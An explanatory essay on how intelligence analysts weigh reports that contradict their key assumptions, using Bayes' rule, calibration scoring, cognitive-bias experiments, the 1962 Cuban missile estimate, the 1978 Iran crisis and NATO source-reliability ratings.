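# How intelligence analysts and forecasters treat evidence that contradicts their premises

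## What an estimate rests on and what counts as an anomaly

An intelligence estimate is a written judgement, often with a probability attached, about something its authors do not know or that has not happened yet. Governments use estimates to judge how many bombers a rival owns, or whether a neighbour is about to start a war. Forecasters outside government similarly put probabilities on election results or on what AI systems will be able to do next year. These judgements depend partly on evidence and partly on beliefs that the author takes as given. Eventually some evidence conflicts with one of those beliefs, and the author has to decide what to give up.

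In the United States the best-known form of estimate is the National Intelligence Estimate, which presents the joint view of the country's intelligence agencies. The CIA's essay collection *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* dates it to October 1950. The agencies had struggled to foresee the North Korean invasion of the South that June and China's entry into the war that autumn. Walter Bedell Smith, the new head of the CIA, wanted estimates that the rest of the government would accept as the most authoritative, and he set up an Office of National Estimates to write them. Sherman Kent, a historian from Yale, ran the office from 1952 to the end of 1967, and much of the field's vocabulary comes from him.

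### Three kinds of statement

Kent (1964), in *Words of Estimative Probability*, sorted the statements in an estimate into three kinds, using the example of an officer briefing colleagues on aerial photographs. The officer points to the map and says there is a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway. This is a known fact, or as close to one as intelligence work gets. The officer adds that it is "almost certainly" a military airfield. Somebody knows whether this is true, but the officer does not and has to infer it from the military aircraft on the field and the look of the support buildings. Kent thought such evidence might bring the officer 90% of the way to certainty. Finally, the officer says the owners could lengthen the runways for strategic bombers, and probably will. Nobody can know that yet, because the owners may not have decided.

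The distinction determines what new evidence can settle. Some Soviet official knew exactly how many Bison bombers the country had, so in principle a good enough source could have answered the question for the Americans. In practice, such facts can be hard to establish. Kent (1964), in *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, mentions that a seemingly solid count of another Soviet bomber, the Bear, had to go up by some 15% in a single year, and that nobody could give a reliable figure for the population of Yemen. But no source, however good, can settle a question about a decision nobody has made. Kent compared this to asking people about next year's holiday, when many have no plan and those who have one may change it. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, make much the same distinction and conclude that analysts should aim to describe the uncertainty around a question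 accurately, even where they cannot reduce it.

In March 1951 a US intelligence estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent had odds of about 65 to 35 in mind, but a State Department official told him that planners there had taken the phrase to mean something much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%. When wording is that loose, a reader cannot tell whether later evidence has changed the analysts' minds. Kent proposed a table that tied phrases to numbers but failed to get it adopted. The idea is now official policy. *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, sets out seven probability bands, in which "unlikely" means 20–45% and "very likely" means 80–95%.

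### Evidence, premise and judgement

The National Intelligence University traces the standards to the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, after which Congress required regular evaluation of analysts' methods. The standards require analysts to distinguish between the underlying information, their assumptions, and their judgements. ODNI defines assumptions as suppositions that frame or support an argument, and notes that they affect how analysts interpret the information. An assumption on which an estimate depends is a premise, which intelligence manuals call a key assumption. Where a premise is the "linchpin" of the argument, analysts must state it and explain what would follow if it were wrong.

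In an invented case, a government has an old dispute with a larger neighbour over an island. The evidence is a set of satellite photographs showing six of the government's landing ships in a southern port. The analyst's premise is that this government avoids any step that could lead to war with the neighbour. The analyst's judgement is that the ships have gathered for the navy's yearly exercise, and that a landing on the island in the next three months is unlikely, with a probability of about 10%. The photographs alone would fit a landing just as well as an exercise, so the judgement rests mainly on the premise. Kent pictured this arrangement as a pyramid with a wide base of facts, sides made of sound assumptions, and the most likely future at the top, as Jack Davis, a former CIA analyst, recalls in the introduction to Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999).

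### Anomalies and four responses to them

Now a dockworker reports that the six ships are loading live ammunition, which the navy does not normally use in exercises. This report is an anomaly, meaning that it would be improbable if the premise were true. Almost any detailed report is improbable, though, so an anomaly deserves attention when a rival premise would make it less surprising. Six ships can tie up in 720 different orders, so whichever order the photographs show was unlikely in advance. But that order was equally unlikely whether or not the government plans a landing, so it doesn't help the analyst decide which is true.

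The analyst can respond in four ways:

- Set the report aside. The analyst files it as dockside gossip, and no belief changes.
- Change a side assumption, meaning some further belief that the analyst can give up to save the premise. Perhaps the dockworker cannot tell live rounds from practice rounds, or perhaps the navy has added live firing to this year's exercise.
- Change the probability. The analyst accepts the report, still believes that the government is cautious, and raises the chance of a landing. This is updating.
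- Change the premise. The analyst decides that the government is willing to risk war over the island. This is premise revision, and it spreads to older evidence. The photographs need a second look, as does last month's cancellation of shore leave, which the analyst had put down to an outbreak of flu.

Any of these responses can be right, since dockworkers do make mistakes and navies do change their exercises, but a wrong response can look just as sensible at the time. Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of military intelligence, described a real change of side assumption in a 1965 article that appears in the CIA training volume *National Intelligence Estimates* (1967). When Soviet freighters bound for Cuba rode oddly high in the water, American experts apparently supposed that Moscow was short of ships and had sent the lumber carriers it could best spare. This explanation fitted the known facts,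 but the ships were carrying missiles.

### How far a report should move a probability

For an analyst who accepts the report and keeps the premise, Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. The rule is simplest in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are those before the report, and the posterior odds are those after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Here the hypothesis that a landing is coming has a prior probability of 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose the analyst thinks such a report would have a 40% chance of turning up if a landing is coming and a 10% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio is then 4, and multiplying the prior odds by it gives posterior odds of 4 to 9, or a probability of about 31%. A landing is now about three times as probable as before but still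 less likely than not.

A second report multiplies the odds again, by a ratio that reflects only the new information it adds. If another dockworker saw the loading independently, and the ratio is again 4, the odds rise to 16 to 9, or 64%. If the second dockworker only heard the story from the first, the ratio is close to 1 and the estimate should stay near 31%. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a paper that revisits the case of Pearl Harbor, treats warning as a problem of this kind, in which an analyst updates on signals that may be independent or correlated and must choose between raising the alarm now and waiting to learn more.

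The premise affects this calculation before any report arrives. The analyst started at 10% because the government seemed cautious. An analyst without that premise might have started at 40%, or odds of 2 to 3, and the first dockworker's report would have raised the odds to 8 to 3, about 73%. The rule also can't correct a premise that the analyst treats as certain, because a certainty has odds of 1 to 0, and multiplying the zero by any number still gives zero. Evidence can count against the premise only once the analyst gives the premise a probability below 100%. Statisticians have several methods for judging when a surprise is large enough to justify that change.

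### Scoring the numbers

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether 10% was a good estimate, but a forecaster's record over many estimates can be checked. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they put at 10% happen about one time in ten, those they put at 70% about seven times in ten, and so on. Even an excellent analyst who puts a hundred events at 10% should expect about ten of them to happen, so one surprise does not prove that a premise is bad. Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast is of little use because it does not distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

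The Brier score also rewards forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Some studies add the squared gaps for both possible outcomes, which doubles every score.

Friedman and Zeckhauser show that counting correct calls, a simpler method, rewards false certainty. They imagine an analyst in the spring of 2012 who thinks it 60% likely that Bashar al-Assad will still rule Syria at the end of the year. If she flatly predicts that he will stay, she can expect 0.6 of a "hit". If she instead earns points equal to the probability she gave to whatever happens, an honest 60–40 split has an expected score of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, still less than the 0.6 she would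 expect from feigning certainty. The Brier score favors the honest estimate, which has an expected penalty of 0.24, compared with 0.40 for false certainty. This matters for anomalies because an analyst whose managers count hits gains nothing by moving from 10% to 31% on the island, since "no landing" is the best call at either figure.

### Signals, noise and the existing model

In practice, analysts seldom get one odd report at a time. In her 1962 study of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, Wohlstetter used two engineering terms, signal and noise, to describe the mix they do get. A signal is evidence that points to an adversary's action or the intention behind it. Noise is the irrelevant and inconsistent signs around it, including those that point the wrong way. *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski 2009), a collection of writings by Wohlstetter and her husband Albert, quotes her conclusion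 that the United States had plenty of relevant evidence before the attack but missed it among a mass of irrelevant material. In the week before the attack, the Navy's staff in Hawaii checked seven reports of Japanese submarines nearby, all of them false.

Whether a report is a signal depends on what the adversary is doing, which analysts may learn only afterwards, but whether it is an anomaly depends on what they believe when they read it. The submarine reports were anomalies to an officer who expected no attack on Hawaii, but they were also noise. Some of the messages that look like plain warnings today were signals but not anomalies. They were ambiguous in 1941, and a reader who already expected Japan to strike southward had no reason to find them strange. The foreword to Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* calls this danger "a poverty of expectations".

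Douglas MacEachin, who headed the CIA's analytical directorate in the mid-1990s, described the general problem in his foreword to Heuer's book. He wrote that analysts too often evaluate new information "through the existing analytic model" when they could use it to reassess the model's premises. He had repeatedly seen experts build a logically valid forecast on plausible premises and agree on it almost unanimously, only for it to turn out "dead wrong" because one of the premises was false. In some of these cases, analysts had drawn the false premise from their own model rather than from observation, and information that should have raised doubts about it had been available all along.

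MacEachin's complaint leaves open how an analyst can tell, at the time, which report should reopen the premise. ODNI now tells analysts not to let earlier judgements constrain them "unduly", but does not say how much is undue. Kent argued for a high bar for reopening estimates when he defended a 1962 estimate that Soviet missiles in Cuba were unlikely. His office reopened an estimate only if the subject was still important and the new evidence was both firm and well out of line with the estimate. It produced 50 to 80 estimates a year, while some ten thousand items of current intelligence came in, and with a lower bar it would have been revising estimates almost daily.

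That is a fair defence against noise, but an office that tests each report separately against the bar, and files those that fall short, will miss their combined weight. Suppose that five independent reports about the island each have a likelihood ratio of 2. Any one of them would move the analyst from 10% to 18%, which is hardly a reason to recall an estimate. Together they multiply the odds by 32 and raise the probability to 78%.

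## How a premise shapes the reading of new reports

In practice, an analyst's premise affects which reports the analyst notices and what the analyst takes them to mean, so it also affects the likelihood ratio the analyst gives each report. The island calculations left out this effect and assigned the ratios as if an analyst could weigh a report before considering the premise.

### From an expectation to a reading

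Richards Heuer, who applied cognitive psychology to intelligence work, writes in his chapter *Perception* that expectations guide analysts towards some reports and away from others, mostly without their noticing. He says analysts tend to interpret an ambiguous report in the way that fits what they already believe. That interpretation then becomes part of what they believe when they read the next report.

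Suppose a harbour pilot reports that the six landing ships are taking on extra fuel. An analyst who expects an exercise assumes it will be a long one and notes that preparations continue. A week later the navy closes the port road to civilians. The exercise is already well established in the analyst's file, so the analyst reads the closure as a routine safety measure. A colleague who expected a landing would by now have recorded the same two reports as preparations for an invasion.

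The effect is stronger when the information is vague and the reader is confident, and intelligence work often meets both conditions. Reports arrive in small pieces, and demand for an explanation peaks within two or three days of an event, before much evidence is in. Heuer quotes an official American review of the period before the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, which found that analysts hastily compared each day's material with the previous day's. Because they never looked at all the contrary evidence together, they never had to reject a large body of it.

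Bruner and Postman (1949), in *On the Perception of Incongruity*, measured how much longer people need to recognise something they do not expect. They briefly showed 28 students at Harvard and Radcliffe five playing cards each, of which between one and four had the wrong colour for their suit, such as a red six of spades or a black four of hearts. Each card appeared three times for 10 milliseconds, then three times for 30, and so on up to a full second, until the student had named it correctly twice running. On average the students needed 28 milliseconds to recognise the normal cards and 114 to recognise the altered ones. They had recognised every normal card by 350 milliseconds, but they still could not recognise about a tenth of the altered cards after a full second.

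Before identifying the altered cards correctly, 27 of the 28 students mistook at least one for an ordinary card, calling the red six of spades the six of hearts, for example, or an ordinary six of spades. Half of them reported a compromise for some of the red cards, such as a purple six or a black card in red light. One student called the black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times in a row. Practice helped students recognize altered cards faster. Those who had already seen two or three needed 84 milliseconds to recognize the next, compared with 360 milliseconds for those whose first card was altered.

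Bruner and Postman concluded from their playing-card experiment that people resist seeing what they do not expect. *Playing Cards with Thomas Kuhn* (Horner and Tung, 2011) re-examined the experiment and reported findings that do not fit this explanation. Resistance may not be needed to explain the long recognition times. Red spades are very rare outside psychology laboratories, so black is a sensible guess for someone who has seen a spade for a twentieth of a second. Whatever the cause, the students needed about four times the exposure to recognise an unexpected card, and an analyst with one blurred photograph may never get the equivalent of a longer look.

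### Impressions that outlast their evidence

People can also keep an interpretation after the report that led them to it is discredited. In another chapter, *Biases in Evaluation of Evidence*, Heuer describes an experiment in which people tried to tell real suicide notes from invented ones. The experimenters told some participants that they were doing well and others that they were doing badly, regardless of their answers. Afterwards the experimenters admitted this, but both the participants and people who had only watched went on believing that the participants were good or bad at the task.

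Heuer's explanation, which he calls speculative, is that people look for a cause when they receive evidence and still have that cause in mind after the evidence has been discredited. One woman attributed her apparent success to her empathy and to what she had learned from reading a novelist who had died by suicide. The experimenters discredited her score but gave her no reason to doubt her empathy or what she had learned.

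An analyst might hear from an agent that a government's admirals fear a neighbour's submarines, and work out a convincing explanation of why they would. If the agent later turns out to have been under that government's control, the explanation is still convincing. The analyst can keep believing it by supposing that even a controlled agent passes on some truths, or by doubting the evidence against the agent.

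### Eight responses to an anomaly

Chinn and Brewer (1993), in *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition*, used the history of science and classroom studies to identify seven ways people respond to data that contradict their theory. When they tested the list in *An Empirical Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science* (1998), they added an eighth response, which is expressing uncertainty about whether the data are valid.

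All eight are available to an intelligence analyst. Suppose a new photograph of the southern port appears to show a field hospital, which this navy does not normally take on exercises. The analyst's premise is still that the government avoids any step that could lead to war.

| Response | What the analyst does with the field hospital |
|---|---|
| Ignore it | Leaves it out of the daily summary and gives no reason |
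| Reject it | Decides that the photo interpreter mistook a canteen for a hospital |
| Profess uncertainty | Writes that nobody can tell from this photograph what the tents are |
| Exclude it | Passes it to the health desk as a question of civilian medicine |
| Hold it in abeyance | Accepts that it is there, cannot explain it, and expects an innocent reason to turn up |
| Reinterpret it | Takes it as one more sign of caution, since a careful government prepares for training accidents |
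| Make a peripheral change | Decides that the government avoids war but likes to frighten its neighbour with a realistic bluff |
| Change the theory | Decides that the government is ready to fight for the island |

Only the last of these is premise revision. The list omits updating because Chinn and Brewer classify whether people keep a theory, not how confident they are in it. An analyst who thinks the tents are probably a canteen could still, and often should, raise their estimate of the chance of a landing by a few percentage points.

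Chinn and Brewer also looked at what makes people choose one response over another. Knowledge can help people explain away evidence that contradicts their views. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez and his colleagues found unusually high levels of iridium in the rock layer from the end of the dinosaurs' era, and argued that a meteor or comet had brought it. Some scientists, drawing on a detailed knowledge of limestone, answered that the iridium could have seeped down from the limestone above. A country expert can similarly use their knowledge to find an innocent reason for a field hospital. But knowledge can also rule out such explanations, as when an expert knows that this navy has never treated training injuries at the port.

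People also rarely give up a theory until they have a plausible replacement. An analyst who cannot see why a cautious government would suddenly invade will probably keep looking for another explanation for the hospital.

### Missiles in Cuba, 1962

Several of the responses seen in schoolchildren and geologists also appear in the records of two well-known intelligence failures. On 19 September 1962, the American intelligence agencies issued a special estimate on the large shipments of Soviet weapons to Cuba. They concluded that Moscow mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attempt to overthrow it. The shipments fitted that aim because they were strengthening Cuba's air and coastal defences.

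"The Military Buildup in Cuba" acknowledged that medium- and intermediate-range ballistic missiles on the island would give the Soviet Union a considerable military advantage. But it judged that deploying them would be incompatible with Soviet practice and policy, because it would mean taking far greater risks than Moscow had taken before.

Kent, whose office produced the estimate, later explained that with no direct evidence of missiles, the estimators relied on what they knew of Soviet leaders. They assumed these leaders were cautious, as they had been in earlier crises. They also assumed Moscow knew how angry Americans were about a communist Cuba and would therefore expect missiles there to bring a military response. Absher, who helped draft the estimate as a newly trained analyst, points out in *Mind-Sets and Missiles* (2009) that the Soviet Union had never put such missiles outside its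 own territory and the Warsaw Pact.

Given these premises, the estimators were unlikely to read the build-up as a warning. Anti-aircraft missiles can protect a friendly government, but they can also keep spy planes away from anything else on the island. The deliveries were consistent with both purposes, and the estimators' premises led them to assume the first.

John McCone, the director of the CIA, disagreed with them. *The Perils of Analysis* (Smith, 2007) reports that he told senior officials on 10 August that Moscow would take the risk. Kent and Ray Cline, who ran the CIA's analysis, opposed this view, but McCone kept to it even after early photographs showed no missiles. Officials were reluctant to send U-2 spy planes over the interior of Cuba because the Soviets might shoot one down shortly before the mid-term elections. Absher credits McCone with getting President Kennedy to approve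 the flights. On 14 October a U-2 photographed a missile site in the west of the island.

Smith quotes a scholarly study that finds no interesting general lesson in McCone's dissent. One correct hunch is indeed weak evidence that McCone had a better method, since few people remember the dissenters who were wrong. But he also pressed for a test. Almost anyone could explain away a refugee's story about a long object on a lorry, but neither McCone nor Kent could have dismissed a clear photograph of a ballistic missile site.

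Kent denied that his analysts had misread the evidence. Human observers had supplied more than a thousand items about Cuba in the six months to 14 October, but the CIA's inspector general could later connect only eight with strategic missiles. Kent thought that two or possibly three of the eight should have made analysts stop and think, and none of those had arrived by 19 September. He doubted that anyone would have picked them out even if they had, because the mass of reports held something to support or destroy almost any hypothesis. Aerial photographs had also repeatedly proved ground observers wrong. Kent argued that a revised estimate in early October should at most have softened the words "highly unlikely" and pointed to a new uncertainty.

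This is a good answer to the charge that analysts overlooked the reports, but Smith's criticism concerns the premises. Nothing in Kent's article suggests that anyone had checked whether Moscow understood American anger. Checking might have led Washington to tell the Soviets plainly how it felt. Smith thinks it debatable whether this would have changed the forecast. But the analysts could at least have stated the premise, so that readers knew what the forecast depended on.

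Kent wondered whether the Soviets had taken American setbacks at the Bay of Pigs, in Berlin and in Laos as signs of weakness. Absher takes a similar view. Smith, following the historian John Lewis Gaddis, thinks that Khrushchev saw the United States as aggressive, mainly feared an invasion of Cuba, and expected that the Americans would not dare to act once the missiles were working. If Smith is right, the estimators understood the Soviet aim but misjudged how the Soviets would pursue it. Kent conceded that the estimators had not argued that the Soviets might see long-range missiles as an even stronger deterrent. So their plentiful evidence of a defensive aim could not rule the missiles out.

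### The Shah's restraint, 1978

In the Iranian case, the premise shaped how analysts interpreted the absence of an event. Devlin and Jervis (1979), in *Analysis of Performance on Iran's Domestic Crisis*, reviewed how CIA analysts followed the growing protests against the Shah from mid-1977 to early November 1978. The political scientist Robert Jervis wrote most of the study as a consultant, according to the National Security Archive (2019), which published the declassified text.

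Most of the analysts started out believing that the Shah was strong and his opponents weak and divided. They expected him to use force if the protests became serious. According to an estimate written on 6 September 1978, the government could use as much force as it needed, and there was relatively little chance of the riots getting out of control. Yet the Shah kept holding back, and many analysts took his restraint as a sign that the protests were not yet serious, rather than as a sign that he was unwilling to crack down.

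The analysts had reasons to doubt that the Shah would crack down. He had wavered all year and had said that his commitment to liberalisation ruled out extensive repression. The United States was also urging him to use as little force as possible. Analysts in Washington underestimated how much pressure their own government was putting on him, according to Defense Media Network's *Prevailing Beliefs*, an article based on the work of James Wirtz, a former student of Jervis.

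The analysts expected the Shah to crack down if the danger became serious, and they expected the opposition to split. Devlin and Jervis saw that almost nothing short of a threat to the regime itself could cast doubt on either belief, because a crackdown or split that had not happened yet could still come later. As long as analysts judged the danger by the Shah's response to it, his restraint would look like good news. They needed a separate measure of the danger, such as the spread of strikes in the oilfields, to recognise that he was in serious trouble and still not acting.

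The two beliefs were also in tension, because a crackdown would probably unite the opposition, while waiting for the opposition to split gave the protests time to grow.

Devlin and Jervis did not think it foolish to expect a crackdown, since history supported the idea and most observers outside the government shared it. They criticized the CIA's analysts for producing no paper on whether the Shah would really use force. The analysts also did not warn readers that evidence against the premise was unlikely to appear until the situation was extremely serious, a problem that alone should have limited everyone's confidence in it.

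Wirtz finds similar reasoning in the mistaken American estimate of Iraq's weapons. Saddam Hussein was obstructing United Nations inspectors even though this did him serious political harm, and analysts believed that no rational leader would do so with nothing to hide. Once they had accepted this, they could explain an inspection that found no weapons by assuming that Iraq had hidden them well.

The premise explains only part of the failure in Iran. In *New Evidence and New Methods for Analyzing the Iranian Revolution*, Connelly, Hicks and colleagues (2021) used computers to analyse State Department documents, including cables to and from American diplomats in Iran. Officials in Iran reported the protests but did not stress how severe they were until too late, and officials in Washington had other events to deal with. Jervis, one of the researchers, had already judged with Devlin in 1979 that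 the analysts could hardly have recognised the full danger much before September.

### When it is reasonable to trust the premise

Heuer thinks analysts cannot read reports without a premise, because nobody could sort so much material without some idea of what to expect, and he calls such mind-sets "neither good nor bad". Setting premises aside would often be unwise even if it were possible. Chinn and Brewer quote the physicist Richard Muller, who estimated that scientists who dismiss every claim of a great new discovery will be right 95% of the time. Bayes' rule supports this attitude up to a point. Overturning a premise with a long record of success should take strong evidence, and when a report is ambiguous, the reading that fits the premise is usually more likely to be right.

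But an analyst who follows the rule cannot count that reading as new support for the premise. Suppose a report about the island fits a landing and an exercise equally well. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so the probability of a landing should stay at 10%. The analyst can still say that the ships are probably there for an exercise. But counting the report as evidence of an exercise, with a ratio of one half, wrongly lowers the odds of a landing from 1:9 to 1:18. After five such reports the odds are 1:288, a probability of about 0.3%, even though none of the reports helped distinguish a landing from an exercise.

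This makes real warnings much less effective. Five independent warnings with a likelihood ratio of 2 each would otherwise have raised the probability to 78%, but now they only bring it back to 10%.

Some experiments also show errors that a sensible premise cannot justify. Heuer describes one in which experimenters projected blurred pictures of everyday things, such as a fire hydrant or a dog on grass, and slowly brought them into focus. People who started with the most blurred version needed a clearer picture to recognise the object than people who started later. They could have ignored the extra, blurrier views, but apparently they formed early guesses and held on to them. If analysts behave the same way, someone who has followed a crisis from its first vague reports may recognise the truth later than a minister who sees the file for the first time. The participants' reasoning in the suicide-note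 experiment is similarly hard to defend, because once people know that their scores were meaningless, the scores should not affect what they believe.

An adversary who knows the premise can also exploit it. Heuer reports in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* that deception seldom fails when it relies on what the target already believes. Even leaks do little to undermine it, because the target tends to interpret them to fit those beliefs. A government that wanted to land on the island would therefore have good reason to announce an exercise.

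### Hindsight and the study of failures

Investigators know how these cases ended, which makes the outcomes look easier to predict than they were. The hindsight chapter of Heuer's book, published by the CIA in 1999, describes an experiment in which people read a 150-word account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas and judged how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who did not know the result put the probability of a British victory at 33.8%, compared with 57.2% among those who had read that the British won. Across six such tests with 547 people, believing that an outcome had happened roughly doubled its apparent probability. Asking people to answer as if they did not know the outcome made little difference.

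Forecasters also tend to remember their predictions as more accurate than they were. In another experiment, 119 people estimated the probabilities of possible events during President Nixon's 1972 visits to Peking and Moscow. Three to six months later, 84% of them remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had occurred. Most subjects in this research were students. Heuer ran a small version with intelligence analysts, and the results suggested the same bias but were not clear-cut.

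Heuer suggests that investigators ask whether the opposite outcome would have seemed predictable from the same information. If Khrushchev had sent only defensive weapons to Cuba, the eight reports would have been false alarms like many others, and few people would blame the analysts for discounting them. Blaming them for that therefore depends on hindsight. Smith's criticism, that the premise about what Moscow understood was untested, would apply even if the estimate had turned out right. Devlin and Jervis made a similar distinction about Iran. They noted that the dominant view is usually correct, or at least closer to the truth than many of its rivals, so they argued for examining alternatives because it improves analysis in general, not because the dominant view had failed this time.

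The choice of cases can also exaggerate the error, since official inquiries usually follow failures. Kent wrote that in hundreds of cases estimates had correctly predicted what a foreign government would do. Those estimates relied on much the same premises, namely that the government's leaders were sane and well informed, and that advisers and national tradition limited their choices. He did not list the cases.

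Suppose a premise that adversaries are cautious holds in 95 estimates out of 100, and analysts explain away contrary reports in all 100. An inquiry into the five failures would find this habit every time and might well blame it, but the habit would also be present in the 95 successes. To measure the harm the habit does, an investigator would have to compare these estimates with others in which analysts took the contrary reports seriously, and count false alarms as well as missed attacks.

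## Doubting the source or doubting the premise

An analyst can often keep a premise by doubting the source of a report that contradicts it. This doubt may be justified, since agents, defectors and dockworkers make many mistakes. How much doubt is justified depends on how often the source is wrong and which kind of mistake it makes.

### What a source's errors allow it to prove

Suppose the analyst of the island dispute has put the chance of a landing at 5%, and an agent in the navy's supply office then reports that one is coming. This agent reports a landing 80% of the time when one is coming and 10% of the time when none is. The likelihood ratio is 80 to 10, or 8, which raises the odds of a landing from 1:19 to 8:19, a probability of about 30%.

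A count shows why that figure is right, even for such a good source. In 1,000 situations like this one, 50 would end in a landing, and the agent would report 40 of them. In the other 950, the agent would raise 95 false alarms. So the agent would be right in 40 of 135 reports.

This agent's false alarms weaken the report more than missed landings do. If the agent never missed a landing but still raised false alarms 10% of the time, the report would lift the probability of a landing to only 34%. Halving the false alarms, with the misses unchanged, would lift it to 46%.

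As with the two dockworkers, a second source helps only as far as it adds new information. An independent source with the same error rates raises the probability to about 77%, while one that repeats the first leaves it at 30%. The two cases can look identical in the analyst's file. NATO's *AJP-2.1*, a draft manual on intelligence procedures, warns of "circular reporting", in which several headquarters pass on one source's report until it seems to come from many. Two agents who never meet can also make the same error, for example if both heard the same rumour in the same barracks.

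### Why a surprising report lowers trust in its source

These sums treat the agent's error rates as known. Usually the analyst is also unsure whether the agent is any good, and the report bears on that question too. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann work through the problem in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). In their basic model, a reliable source always reports the truth, while an unreliable one answers as if at random, without regard to the truth. Let *h* be the prior probability of the event, *r* the probability that the source is reliable, and *a* the probability that an unreliable source would report the event. After a report that the event is coming, the probability that the source is reliable becomes

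*hr* / (*hr* + *a*(1 − *r*))

The agent in the supply office fits this model if the analyst thinks there is a 70% chance that the agent is reliable, and that an unreliable agent would report a landing one time in three. These figures reproduce the 80% and 10% above. When the report arrives, the analyst should raise the chance of a landing from 5% to 30%, as before, and lower the chance that the agent is reliable from 70% to 26%. Both changes come from the same calculation.

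Trust falls whenever *h* is smaller than *a*, meaning the event is less likely to happen than an unreliable source is to predict it. An analyst who had put the chance of a landing at 40% would trust the agent slightly more after the report, raising that trust to 74%. Two careful analysts can therefore disagree more about the agent's reliability after reading the same report.

The analyst is right to trust the agent less only if the low prior is justified. Years of watching this government back away from fights would justify the 5% and make it evidence against the agent. But if the 5% rests on habit, the analyst is trusting the agent less for disagreeing with an untested belief. A source with a good record also loses less trust after a surprising report. Had the analyst been 99% sure that the agent was reliable, the same report would have cut that trust only to 94%, and would have raised the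 chance of a landing to 94% as well.

The loss of trust should also be reversible. If an independent source of the same quality then reports a landing, trust in the first agent rises back to 67%. An analyst who dropped the agent after the first report would never make this correction.

The most common mistake is probably to count the premise twice, once in the low prior probability of a landing and again in the lowered trust in the agent. The analyst lowers trust in the agent to 26% because a landing seemed unlikely, then starts again from 5% and weighs the same report as if it came from an agent who is only 26% likely to be reliable. That gives a probability of about 10%, when the correct answer is 30%.

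Heuer describes a cruder shortcut, in which people tend to judge a source either reliable or unreliable. They then ignore a report they reject and treat one they accept as certain. For the supply-office agent, they would assign a probability of 5% or 100%, never 30%. The error grows when a judgement depends on several reports all being true. If three independent reports are each 80% likely to be accurate, the chance that all three are accurate is only 51%.

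### NATO's two ratings

Armies have long tried to keep these questions apart by grading the source and the information separately. In the NATO system, a letter from A ("completely reliable") to E ("unreliable") rates the source's record, and F means nobody can judge it. A number from 1 to 6 rates the information's credibility. A report from a usually reliable source that is probably true gets a B2.

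Whether the numbers penalise a report for contradicting what analysts already believe depends on their definitions. Dragos posted the wording of a 2003 NATO standard to a working group's forum, and on credibility it comes to this:

| Rating | Label | When a rater should use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmed by other sources | The information certainly has a different origin from what is already on file about the subject |
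| 2 | Probably true | Independence is uncertain, but earlier reports make the information likely enough |
| 3 | Possibly true | Confirmation is lacking, but the report does not conflict with the target's past behaviour |
| 4 | Doubtful | The report tends to conflict with the target's reported or established behaviour |
| 5 | Improbable | The report flatly contradicts earlier information, or conflicts markedly with established behaviour |
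| 6 | Truth cannot be judged | There is no known behaviour to compare the report with |

The 2003 scale therefore marks down reports that depart from an established pattern of behaviour. If a government has always avoided war, an unconfirmed report that it is about to start one gets a 4 or a 5, however good the source. That rating can be reasonable as a summary of how likely the report is to be true, because such a summary should include the prior. But an analyst who later sees "improbable", and does not know that the rater chose it because the government is usually cautious, may discount the report again for the same reason.

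The definitions also overlap. If two independent agents report the landing, their accounts confirm each other but conflict with established behaviour, so a rater could justify either a 1 or a 5.

The later NATO draft lists the labels without these criteria and replaces "confirmed by other sources" with "completely credible". Omitting the criteria removes the written instruction to mark anomalies down, but leaves each rater to decide what "improbable" means. The draft also warns analysts about the natural inclination to leave out anything unexpected or unpalatable. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures* (2016), the published edition of the manual, is no longer active.

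NATO tells raters to judge a source's reliability (the letter) and a report's credibility (the number) independently. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) tested whether 37 US Army captains near the end of an intelligence course did this. The Army used the same scales but called credibility "accuracy". In one task, the captains saw a report's letter and estimated the chance that it carried each number, or saw the number and estimated the chance of each letter. Ten captains treated the two ratings as unrelated, while the other 27 expected them to match, so that a report from a C source would most likely be rated 3. Asked directly, 24 of the 37 said they could not truly make the two judgements independently.

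Raters in the field seem to have had the same trouble. In an earlier Army exercise that Samet describes, matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3 made up 87% of all ratings, and B2 alone made up 74%. When most reports get the same rating, analysts can't use it to distinguish between them.

When the letter and the number conflicted, the captains mostly followed the number. They read pairs of reports that predicted attacks on different camps. One report in each pair had the better source and the other had the better accuracy rating. In the first session, the captains chose the report with the better accuracy rating 72% of the time. They gave a report from a completely reliable source a 74% chance of being true if it was rated "possibly true", but 38% if it was rated "improbable". A confirmed report from an unreliable source got about 75%. Under the 2003 definitions, a conflict with the target's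 past behaviour is enough to move a report from "possibly true" to "improbable".

Individual captains agreed closely on which combinations were better, but not on what those combinations meant. Their figures for a "fairly reliable" source ranged from 40% to 80%. In the supply-office example, a difference that large could determine whether anyone warned the government.

*A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) also cites experiments in which officers gave credibility more weight than reliability, contrary to NATO's assumptions. It proposes a formal system that starts from credibility and then adjusts it for the source's reliability. But the preference for credibility may depend on the task. Canadian and British analysts who saw only the ratings, with no report attached, gave the two about equal weight when judging how useful or informative a report would be.

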